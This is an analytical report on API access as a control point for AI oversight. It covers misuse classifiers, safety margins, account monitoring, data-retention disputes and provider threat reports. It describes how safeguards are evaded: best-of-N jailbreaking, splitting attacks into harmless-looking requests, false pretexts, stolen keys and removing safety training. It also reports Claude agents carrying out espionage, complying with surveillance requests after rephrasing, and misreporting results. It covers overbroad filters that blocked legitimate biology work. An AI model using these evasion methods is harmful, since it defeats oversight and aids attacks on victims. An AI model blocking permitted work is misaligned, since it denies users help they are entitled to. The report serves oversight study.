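# API access as a control point for AI oversight, and how long it can last

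## What is API inference, and why could it serve as a control point?

API inference means running an AI model on a company's own servers and sending users only the model's answers. People reach most of the strongest models this way, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 family. Because users never hold a copy of the model, the company can monitor how they use it, check who they are, refuse requests and withdraw the model. That makes the company's servers a possible control point, a stage that most activity must pass through, run by a few operators who can observe the activity and refuse it. Banks are control points for money in the same way, as telephone companies are for calls. How far AI oversight could rely on this arrangement depends on what a model is and where it runs.

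### Weights, inference and APIs

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. During training, computers adjust the weights over an enormous body of text until the model predicts that text well. After that the weights stay fixed, and almost everything the model can do comes from them. They can be stored in a file. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 405 gigabytes at one byte each and fit on an ordinary external drive.

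Inference means running the finished model. The program converts the prompt into numbers, uses the model's weights to compute the next fragment of a word, and repeats this until the answer is complete. A large model is cheap to store but expensive to run. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculated that Llama 3.1 405B in that compact form needed at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 at early 2025 prices, not counting servers and electricity. Much smaller models could already run on a personal computer at the time.

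An application programming interface (API) is a set of rules by which one program requests something from another. An AI provider publishes a web address and a message format. The customer's software sends a prompt to that address with a secret key that identifies the paying account. The provider's servers run the model on the prompt, which is called inference, and return the text. The provider usually charges per word fragment. "Provider" here means whoever serves the model, which may not be the company that trained it.

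The alternative is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that people often call such models "open source" when the developer has withheld the training data and pipeline. That hardly matters for control, because the weights alone are enough to run the model, fine-tune it (train it further) and share copies. OpenAI serves GPT-6 only from its own or its partners' servers, but lets anyone download gpt-oss-120b.

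### Who sees what along the way

Suppose a student types a chemistry question into a study app that runs on an OpenAI model. The app adds its own instructions and sends the question to OpenAI with the app's API key. The app's maker knows the most about the student, including an email address, the full history of questions and probably a payment record. OpenAI knows whose key it is but may know nothing about the student. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, recommends but does not require that each request include a "safety identifier", a scrambled but stable code for each end user. If OpenAI blocks that code, the app's maker has to stop the student from opening a second account.

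The arrangement is similar inside a large firm. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a system that one financial company placed between its staff and several AI vendors. Employees sign in with an internal credential, and the company's key for each vendor stays hidden from them. The company can tie every request to a person and their place in the hierarchy, while the vendor receives requests under the company's key.

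Then there are resellers and gateways, which buy access to many models and pass it on through a single API. What they tell the provider varies a good deal:

- Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a gateway that forwards an opaque code for each end user, where the app supplies one, to whichever provider answers the request.
- According to OpenRouter's *User Tracking*, OpenRouter folds such a code into a hashed identity. Requests that come without a code all share one account-level identity, so a provider that blocks a single abuser can end up blocking everyone on that account.
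- DuckDuckGo, the privacy-minded search company, removes identity on purpose. DuckDuckGo's *How does Duck.ai protect my privacy?* explains that it deletes IP addresses and other personal metadata, so that requests to OpenAI or Anthropic appear to come from DuckDuckGo itself.

A gateway's customers also cannot see which model answered them, and *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) warns that a gateway may swap in a cheaper one without telling them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) documents a market in "shadow APIs", which sell access to leading models in regions the providers exclude, although the providers' terms forbid resale. A provider presumably cannot tell a careful shadow reseller from an ordinary customer.

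Cloud marketplaces split the provider's role between the model's developer and the cloud company. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, serves other companies' models through a product named Bedrock. For Claude Fable 5.2, AWS's *Data retention* page states that AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days unless a customer has obtained an exemption, and that AWS may have people review them because the developer, Anthropic, requires human review as a condition of access. Anthropic does not receive the content. Under its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* policy, AWS can also question an account holder about suspicious use and suspend access if the reply is unsatisfactory or never comes.

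For these reasons, API access is a less clear-cut control point than the term suggests. Tse and colleagues accept that API providers can monitor usage, but say that providers' view of what customers do with the output "remains narrow".

### Four powers, and what publication does to them

A provider has four powers over a model it hosts. It can observe how the model is used, because every prompt and answer passes through its machines, and it can run a misuse classifier there (a smaller automated system that flags or blocks harmful requests). It can identify users through their account and payment details or, more strictly, through a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a banking practice in which a business verifies who a customer is and judges the risk they pose. It can refuse a single request, a single user or a whole organisation. It can also withdraw the model from everyone at once.

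Each of these controls depends on the request reaching the provider's machines. When someone runs a downloaded copy, the provider receives no request, so it can't observe or refuse the use or identify the user. It also can't withdraw the model, because people keep the copies they have downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. If testers had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, OpenAI could only have published a corrected file and hoped that people switched. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy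 for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that every check has to come before the weights are released, because the developer can't intervene afterwards.

Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, which builds some protection into the weights, but a determined owner of the weights can remove it. In one experiment collected in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Filters outside the model are even easier to remove, because the owner can choose not to run them. Hosting a model doesn't guarantee protection either. In another case from the same collection, researchers stripped the protections from a closed model through its provider's fine-tuning service, although a provider can shut down such a service.

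Many people use open-weight models through a host rather than downloading them. The host then has the four powers over its own customers, at least in principle, though it can choose to give one up. For example, Tinfoil runs gpt-oss-120b for DuckDuckGo's users inside a sealed hardware environment, where Tinfoil cannot read the prompts. If one host turns a customer away, the customer can also look for another host of the identical model, which is impossible with a model that only its developer and a few partners serve.

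The other is hardware. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models take so much computing and expertise to run and modify that the misuse risk comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open models, co-wrote that framework and has an interest in the conclusion. The Llama figures above give the conclusion some support, but less than the purchase price implies, because anyone with a credit card can rent chips by the hour.

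### Where the idea came from

The case for keeping models behind an interface comes mainly from Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022). AI researchers had been debating "publication norms", meaning which models, code and findings to share and which to hold back. Shevlane thought the question was badly framed, because a developer can let people use a model, within limits, without giving them a copy of it.

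Shevlane argues that developers cannot limit a model to good uses by withholding some of the information about it, because no amount of know-how permits only those uses. The example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that often produced offensive text. Its makers published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to generate replies. Users could not generate any replies without that code, but if they found a substitute online, they could use the model for anything.

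Shevlane's scheme has two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use a system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from getting round the use controls by altering or rebuilding the system. A cloud service makes both kinds much easier to apply. With GPT-3, the working example, OpenAI allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords from a passage, banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones case by case. It could enforce and change these rules because it could see the traffic.

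The obvious objection to relying on API access is that it gives a great deal of power to a few companies with products to sell. Shevlane replies that governments can regulate the companies' decisions about access, as they do when they forbid shops to sell alcohol to minors. Shevlane also argues that publishing a model does not really distribute power, because each user can use the model but has no say over how others use it, just as making handcuffs widely available has not spread the power of arrest. The first reply holds only as far as governments do step in. The second seems to me to assume too easily that power is the only thing at stake.

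Publishing a model also has benefits that an API does not offer. Tse and colleagues list several: outsiders can audit the model itself, hospitals or firms can run it where sensitive data must stay on site, and users depend less on a few suppliers.

A second line of work came from the regulation of computing power. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require cloud companies to run KYC checks on customers who rent very large amounts of AI computing. Their argument resembles Shevlane's. A cloud company can cut off rented computing at any moment, whereas nobody can take back a chip or control its use once it leaves the country. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, expanded the proposal to give cloud companies four jobs: securing models against theft, keeping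 records, verifying what customers are doing, and enforcing rules by limiting access. These jobs have precedents in other industries. Airlines check passengers' identities and deny boarding, some governments make telecoms companies retain data on customers' activity, and banks must keep records and block illicit flows of money.

Both proposals are about renting out computers, mainly for training models. Egan and Heim exclude inference. Heim and colleagues exclude services that offer ready-made models, noting only that the same four jobs could help if governments wanted to regulate those too. Ansari (2026) extends the argument to API calls in *Beyond Training* and finds that it applies in principle but is harder to put into practice. A company training a large model is a big, identifiable customer with a long-running workload, while API traffic consists of huge numbers of small requests, many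 of them generated by other programs.

Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing inference, from usage metering to output filters and off-switches, and found that fifteen already have a commercial basis in production. Using them for governance, however, requires a host that wants to cooperate. Ansari rated none of the twenty adequate against a state-level actor that runs its own servers. The ratings are largely one person's judgment (a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five), but the conclusion about state-level actors hardly depends on the exact scores, because an actor that owns the server can switch off a filter.

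### When a control point holds

Four conditions follow from these arguments, and a control point that fails any one of them is in trouble.

1. There are few operators. A regulator can deal with a handful of companies and notice when one of them stops complying. Heim and colleagues make much of the fact that far fewer companies can host frontier AI than can run a bank.
2. Refused users have no equal substitute. If they can get the same result elsewhere, refusal only moves the activity, an effect known as displacement. For cloud computing the worry is a country with laxer rules. For AI models it is also a downloadable model of similar ability, so much depends on how far open-weight models trail the best hosted ones.
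3. Operators can tell harmful use from legitimate use. A question about how a virus spreads may come from a vaccine laboratory or from someone with worse plans, in identical words. Cloud companies face a version of this problem: they can measure how much computing a customer consumes and usually tell training from inference, but they cannot learn what data went into the training without access to the customer's code and data.
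4. Operators must act, or want to. Airlines check identities because the law requires it. An AI provider earns money on the requests it serves and none on those it refuses, so without a legal duty its diligence rests on reputation, fear of liability and the convictions of the people in charge.

The conditions conflict with one another. A provider that acts more zealously on the fourth will refuse more legitimate customers by mistake, and each mistake gives someone a reason to look for a substitute, but the second condition requires that there be none. The same four conditions apply to payment networks, telephone carriers and cloud companies, which are older examples of this arrangement.

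### Use inside the company

Even a control point that met all four would cover only what passes through the API. A developer that runs a model for its own staff or uses it for its own research is both operator and user, with no outside party between the two. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that developers now use AI systems to automate major parts of their safety and oversight work, and it calls for infrastructure to inform outside authorities of internal deployments that cross regulatory thresholds.

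Heim and colleagues anticipated the gap for cloud computing and wanted their rules to cover companies that use their own data centres, so that no company could avoid the rules by calling the work internal. The EU's AI Act covers internally deployed systems, with narrow exceptions, but Ansari finds that the means of applying the Act's duties to a company's own inference are still undeveloped.

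## What can a provider detect in its traffic?

Observing use matters most of a provider's four powers, because a provider can only refuse or ban what it has noticed. Providers handle far too many prompts and answers for people to read, so they work in stages. They look at the account, scan each request automatically, block or reroute the ones that look dangerous, search for patterns over days and across accounts, and pass a small remainder to human investigators. Anthropic has published a good deal about how it does this, but it has an interest in looking effective, and outsiders can check few of its figures.

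### What the account shows

Before any software reads a prompt, the provider knows the customer's email address, means of payment and network address, and when and how heavily the account sends requests. This metadata is easy to collect and is most useful for linking accounts to each other. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers abuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, investigators tied a second group of accounts to a Chinese surveillance operation because it used the same infrastructure as the first group. In another, two operations linked to local Chinese security organs had connected through the same exit point of a commercial VPN, which hides a user's location.

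Metadata is much less useful for establishing who someone is. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic suspended both for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

A stolen API key makes the metadata misleading because the requests appear under the name of the customer who lost it. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys. The attacker's requests were mixed in with the owners' ordinary traffic.

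### Reading each request

The next stage is the misuse classifier. Anthropic runs several at once, each a version of Claude instructed or fine-tuned to detect one kind of violation during the conversation.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the model's cybersecurity classifier. A small program called a probe checks all traffic by reading the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer. The model has to compute these anyway, so checking them takes little extra computation. The probe passes anything related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. Only the company running the model has access to the activations, so a customer or a gateway could not add this check.

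Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of harmful exchanges, variants that imitate jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), and attacks generated by its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because it considers these the main route to large-scale abuse.

Detecting harmful use requires deciding what counts as harmful. IT Brief reports that Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use, and allows, monitors or blocks them accordingly. Anthropic prohibits requests that would help attackers far more than defenders, such as requests for ransomware. It applied this principle to Fable 5.1 by letting the model search source code for vulnerabilities, but not compiled programs. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers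 often don't. Anthropic concedes that this rule is only a proxy, because some people have innocent reasons to examine compiled programs.

Providers can detect harmful material much more easily when it is already known. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares an uploaded file's digital fingerprint with those of known images. Hash matching doesn't work for a question about a virus or a network, because there is no known file to compare it with.

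A classifier also has to be running to detect anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on about 133 million exchanges with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026.

### Blocking, rerouting and the safety margin

When a classifier fires, the provider can refuse to answer or send the request to a weaker model. Anthropic took the second approach with Claude Fable 5, launched on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but it has extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on its answers). If one of these fired, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user was notified. Users with harmless questions therefore still got a decent answer, while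 harmful requests got no more help than a model already on sale would give.

The weaker model makes false alarms less harmful, so Anthropic chose to accept more of them. Suppose all requests lie along a line from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, and a classifier blocks everything past some boundary. If the boundary sits where requests become ambiguous, small errors let dangerous requests through. Anthropic deliberately moved it well into the harmless end, so the classifier also blocks requests that are probably benign. Anthropic calls this range of requests the "safety margin", and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

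The margin also limits the harm from small jailbreaks, because a trick that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic says this happened in June, when Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. Every other model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags routine coding and debugging more often.

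Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Outside testers saw higher rates because they asked different questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions, and Vals AI, another tester, found refusal rates of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. These figures are compatible with Anthropic's, because an average over all sessions includes many people who never mention biology and so doesn't show how the model behaved for a biologist. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* said the filters "appear quite sensitive" and could be frustrating, but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to set them that way.

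The biology filter was the least precise. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch so that it could release the model while it worked on a more precise filter. Such a filter is hard to build because useful research can involve dangerous material. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake venom. Over several weeks Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the set of written rules about what to block and what to allow, and described the harmless uses in detail. It consulted experts, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier.

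In August Anthropic announced that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its tests. Questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork now mostly go through, while virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model (by then Opus 5). So Anthropic had come to regard the eliminated fallbacks as unnecessary, which gives some idea of how wide the safety margin had been. It checked that the new classifier would still "generally" fire on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement includes no figure for what the classifier misses.

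Later false-positive figures are not always comparable with earlier ones. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic widened the cybersecurity margin again and also reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Both can be true because by then it counted only unintended blocks as false positives, which left out harmless requests inside the margin.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a provider handles 100 million conversations and 1 in 100,000 is malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

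| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 99,999 | 100,949 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 99,899,001 | 99,899,051 |
| All conversations | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 100,000,000 |

In a hypothetical example where 950 of about 101,000 flagged conversations are malicious, the precision (the share of flags that are correct) is 0.94%. The true frequency of malicious use isn't public, but for any rare kind of misuse, most flags will be false alarms.

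Catching more of the malicious conversations would barely raise precision. Even if the provider detected all 1,000, precision would rise only to 0.99%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise it to close to 9%. A safety margin lowers precision because it flags more harmless conversations. If the provider flagged 5% of conversations, about the upper limit Anthropic gave for Fable 5's sessions, at most 1,000 of the five million flagged conversations could be malicious.

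The reasonable response to an alarm therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Sending an innocent person's question to a slightly weaker model is a nuisance, and a provider may accept thousands of such mistakes for each real catch. Closing a paying customer's account or reporting someone to the police would be indefensible if the alarm had a 1% chance of being right.

One remedy is to run a second check on the flagged conversations. Suppose it keeps 95% of the correctly flagged conversations and only 1% of the wrongly flagged ones. About 900 malicious conversations and 1,000 harmless ones remain, so precision rises to nearly half. This is presumably one reason to follow a probe with a more careful model. But the calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If the first check flagged a harmless conversation because it reads like an attack, the second may well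 flag it too.

### Patterns across sessions and accounts

A provider can also judge whole accounts instead of single conversations. Suppose the same 100 million conversations come from five million accounts with 20 conversations each, and the 1,000 malicious ones all come from 50 of those accounts. If the provider lists only accounts with at least three flagged conversations, the list would include nearly all of the 50 malicious accounts and about six harmless ones that reached three flags by chance. About nine in ten listed accounts would then be malicious, even though the classifier and its error rates are the same.

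This works less well in practice, for two reasons. First, flags on harmless users are not random. A penetration tester, whose job is to attack clients' systems with their permission, may trigger the classifier every day and look exactly like a repeat offender. Anthropic verifies such people and loosens the safeguards for them, although its *Cyber Verification Program* warns that even approved users may have some permitted work blocked. Second, attackers can spread their work over many accounts, each with too few flags to stand out, so it is very important to link accounts through shared infrastructure.

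Detecting attacks that stretch over many requests requires a record of past traffic. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly for this purpose, and some business customers object to the retention.

Investigators used to take an elaborate operation as a sign that a government was behind it. Anthropic now considers sophistication unreliable evidence of who is responsible, since AI supplies much of the skill. In a study of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic found that how people orchestrated their AI tools separated high-risk from low-risk users better than their technical ability did.

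### What is left for people

Suppose the 100 million conversations in the example were one week's traffic and a reviewer needed five minutes for each flag. Reviewing the 101,000 flags would take about 8,400 hours, or the full working week of some 210 people. Each reviewer would read more than a hundred harmless conversations for every malicious one. People who do that all day get used to clicking "harmless", and the reviewers would also be reading many innocent strangers' conversations. Human review is therefore practical only for appeals and for cases that automated stages have already narrowed down.

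Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day, far more than investigators could have examined individually. The bans cover breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions as well as dangerous use, so most of them probably have little to do with weapons or hacking.

Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in those six months, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of the appeals. In the previous six months, it received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, about 3%. Neither percentage is an error rate for bans as a whole, because many people who lose an account wrongly will just open another or go to a competitor instead of appealing. It is unclear from the figures why the share of successful appeals more than tripled. Still, tens of thousands of people lost access by mistake and got it back only because they appealed.

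### The campaign of September 2025

The best-documented case of monitoring is an espionage operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed in November. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

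The group had built an attack system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An operator chose a target, and the system divided the attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several instances of Claude working in parallel. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences. Claude carried out jobs such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, each of which looked proper on its own.

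Claude mapped the targets' systems, searched for weaknesses, and wrote and tested code to exploit them. A person then reviewed the findings and approved the break-in. After that, Claude collected passwords, used them to reach further systems, copied out data and sorted it by its value to an intelligence service. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes reported having passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

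Anthropic says it eventually detected the group because the attack was sustained, but does not specify which alarm this set off. Investigators later found other signs that were visible only in the traffic as a whole. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, which no person could do by hand. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote back, which indicated that it was analysing stolen material rather than answering questions.

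The investigation took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude to go through the data. Afterwards, Anthropic improved its cybersecurity classifiers and began working on ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

This was arguably a success for monitoring, but a late one, because the group had already broken into some of its targets by the time anyone noticed. The report doesn't say when the campaign started, so outsiders can't tell how long it ran undetected. Closing an account stops the attacker from using Claude through it but doesn't remove the attacker from a victim's network, and Anthropic found evidence that the group had given other teams lasting access. Anthropic also acknowledges that it could see only what the group did with Claude.

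### What else providers have caught

The cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report range from fake dating apps to espionage. One Russian-speaking group, whose methods match public descriptions of the state-linked hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than twenty organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until they no longer did. Another actor stole keys from one vendor, then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days as it tried and failed to reach an unreleased Claude model.

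The surveillance cases are more troubling because Claude helped with some of the requests. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units that it associates with Iranian paramilitary and domestic security agencies. Claude had refused their explicit requests to profile people and write propaganda but had helped with many of their requests for surveillance software. In a Chinese case, Claude refused to write a "stability maintenance" report, but after the user rephrased the request, it named ten private citizens as targets for control. In a related case, it complied over many sessions and no safeguard stopped it. Anthropic admits that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly".

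Much of this software would look unremarkable to a classifier. A tool that collects social media profiles is ordinary programming, and the harm comes from who uses it and against whom. In Mali, one subscriber, probably a consultant, used Claude to build a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, which stopped further development, but the finished platform stayed in operation because it runs on the customer's own computers with local AI models.

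### What threat reports cannot count

A threat report covers only the operations its publisher noticed, and the number it missed can't be worked out from the number it caught. If a provider reports twice as many cases as the year before, misuse may have doubled or detection may have improved. Anthropic also selects the cases it describes, and says that they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones, so they are weak evidence of which kinds of misuse are common. Victims and governments can confirm some intrusions, but outsiders can't check most of the detail because they have no access to the underlying conversations. After the September report came out, The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained more broadly that Anthropic says things "that cannot be verified".

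One finding in the September report shows how easily such evidence can mislead. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse involved Fable or Mythos models. Strong safeguards could explain this, but so could undetected misuse. Fable 5 was also on general sale for little more than two of the about nine months the report covers, and attackers were managing quite well with the weaker models.

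Deliberate testing gives a better idea of what gets through, because the testers know what they tried. In Anthropic's bounty programme for Fable 5, over 1,000 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole range of harmful behaviour. The UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first trial.

The methods that work best against classifiers tend to be those already seen in the campaigns: giving a false but plausible reason, splitting a task into harmless-looking parts, and using someone else's account. Ansari therefore considers existing commercial tools ready for use only against people of low to medium capability.

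Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. It never got a working attack from Fable alone. In ten sessions, the testers divided the job into requests that Anthropic's policy permits individually. In four of those sessions, they got a working exploit after a weaker AI model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have achieved much the same on their own. But anyone monitoring only the Fable side of those sessions would mostly have seen requests for fixes, tests and explanations.

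## Can a provider monitor use without keeping customers' data?

A provider can detect misuse spread over many requests only from a record of those requests, and some of the largest customers have contracts that forbid the provider from keeping one. Under a zero data retention (ZDR) contract, the provider checks each prompt and answer as it passes, then normally discards both. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each designed a system to get around this conflict, in which software examines records that the customer stores or holds the keys to. Both designs work fairly well for an honest customer, but they differ a good deal when the customer is the one misusing the model.

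### What a single request does not show

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* lists best-of-N jailbreaking as one of its threats. The attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one works. If each version has a 0.5% chance of getting past the safeguards, 500 attempts have a 92% chance of at least one success. The successful prompt may just look odd on its own, but all 500 together are obviously an attack.

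Other misuse produces no failed attempts. The espionage group that Anthropic caught in September 2025 split its break-ins into tasks that each looked legitimate. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds the case of an AI agent that continues after its user has told it to stop, where the instruction and the agent's failure to follow it may be in different requests.

A provider can still monitor some use under zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers for ZDR customers and may also keep the text of exchanges that its automated systems flag. Any provider that charges by use also has to count it. Several hundred blocked prompts from one account would therefore stand out. But the provider doesn't keep the text of unflagged requests, so it can't go back and read one that a later request makes look suspicious. It also can't compare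 the wording of unflagged requests across accounts to piece together a task that someone split into harmless-looking parts.

### The dispute of summer 2026

On 9 June 2026, the day Claude Fable 5 launched, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) on its strongest models. It required prompts and answers from these "Covered Models" to be kept for 30 days, even when customers used the models through cloud companies. Consumer plans did not change, because Anthropic already kept those conversations. Only a small group of approved reviewers could read the retained text, typically after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did. Anthropic deleted the text after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required otherwise.

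Companies with ZDR contracts had to turn on retention for at least part of their account to use the new models. Many declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, declined to run its verified tests on the model because its private test questions would have ended up in Anthropic's logs.

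Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives the company's account of the objections. A firm that lets another vendor hold its data has to notify its own customers and amend contracts. Many regulated firms must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. For them, review by Anthropic staff was a problem no matter how well it was logged. In its August risk report, Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule, and that the company could lose business if competitors did not adopt a similar one.

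OpenAI did not follow, promising on 19 August to keep offering ZDR on its most capable models and previewing a system called Private Safety Processing (PSP). The next day Bloomberg reported that Anthropic planned to soften its rule, and on 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) alongside Fable 5.1. It had consulted more than 100 customers, including a group made up of the security chiefs of the largest US banks.

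Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, described this as a retreat after pushback from enterprises. The Stack stressed that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. Both descriptions are fair, because Anthropic gave up holding the records itself but still required customers to keep them.

Until EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use the Fable models with ordinary ZDR for their own internal applications, according to its *Covered Models*. Classifiers still ran on each request, and Anthropic could withdraw the arrangement. But for most of the autumn, it served its strongest generally available models to some customers without the analysis it had called necessary in June. It may have judged these customers unlikely to misuse the models. A rival was also offering them ZDR.

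Both systems had launched by late November. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 24 November that EFS had entered public beta. That month, OpenAI's developer guide listed "ZDR with Private Safety Processing" as a setting for approved customers. The guide also cites the technical white paper that OpenAI had promised for September.

### From a request to a flag

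A request goes through much the same stages under EFS and PSP:

1. The model answers on the provider's servers, or on a cloud partner's, and classifiers check the exchange as they would for anyone else.
2. A copy of the exchange goes into storage. EFS can send it to the customer's own account at Amazon, Microsoft or Google. PSP offers two options: ZDR customers must set up storage that they control, while other customers' content sits on OpenAI's servers.
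3. Encryption protects the stored copy. EFS customers can use their own keys. For content on its own servers, OpenAI said in August that customers would control the keys and its staff would have no copy.
4. The provider's software reads the stored exchanges together. Anthropic's software covers a rolling window of traffic and looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. OpenAI's looks for repeated probing of safeguards, coordination between accounts, threats disguised as research, and agents that exceed their instructions.
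5. If the software finds a worrying pattern, it raises a flag. Under EFS the flag goes to the customer. Under PSP the customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI gets only a category and a severity.
6. Someone reviews the flag. EFS customers use their own staff, with no review by Anthropic employees required. PSP customers investigate in their own records, while OpenAI decides from its signal whether to take action against the account. A customer who disagrees can choose to show OpenAI the content.

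Anthropic charges customers nothing for EFS, but the cloud company bills them for the storage. Some features also stop working, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, including batch processing and Anthropic-hosted agents, which both need Anthropic to store data.

Both companies also keep ways to regain access to customers' content. OpenAI may make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer after written notice. It can then put the customer on "Private Retention", in which it stores encrypted content that staff don't read unless the law requires it. To investigate or prevent severe risk, it can instead impose "Safety Retention", in which staff may read content that the classifiers flag. OpenAI also keeps images that may show child abuse for manual review, regardless of the contract.

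Private Retention can miss patterns that span several requests. OpenAI's guide allows for keeping flagged content and "a sample of requests", but doesn't give the size of the sample. If it were one request in ten, chosen at random, an attacker who split a task into five harmless-looking requests would have all five sampled only once in 100,000 tries. Sampling whole sessions would work much better, unless the attacker spread the work over several sessions.

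Anthropic may keep flagged prompts and answers for up to two years. The provision allowing this appears under a heading that covers every arrangement, but its text mentions ZDR and health-data contracts, not EFS. It is therefore unclear how the provision fits with the promise that an EFS customer's records stay in the customer's cloud.

### Who learns about a flag

In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), published on 24 August, Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia described the dispute as one in which Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. A week later, Anthropic announced a system in which the customer can hold both, moving from a stricter position than OpenAI's on this point to a looser one.

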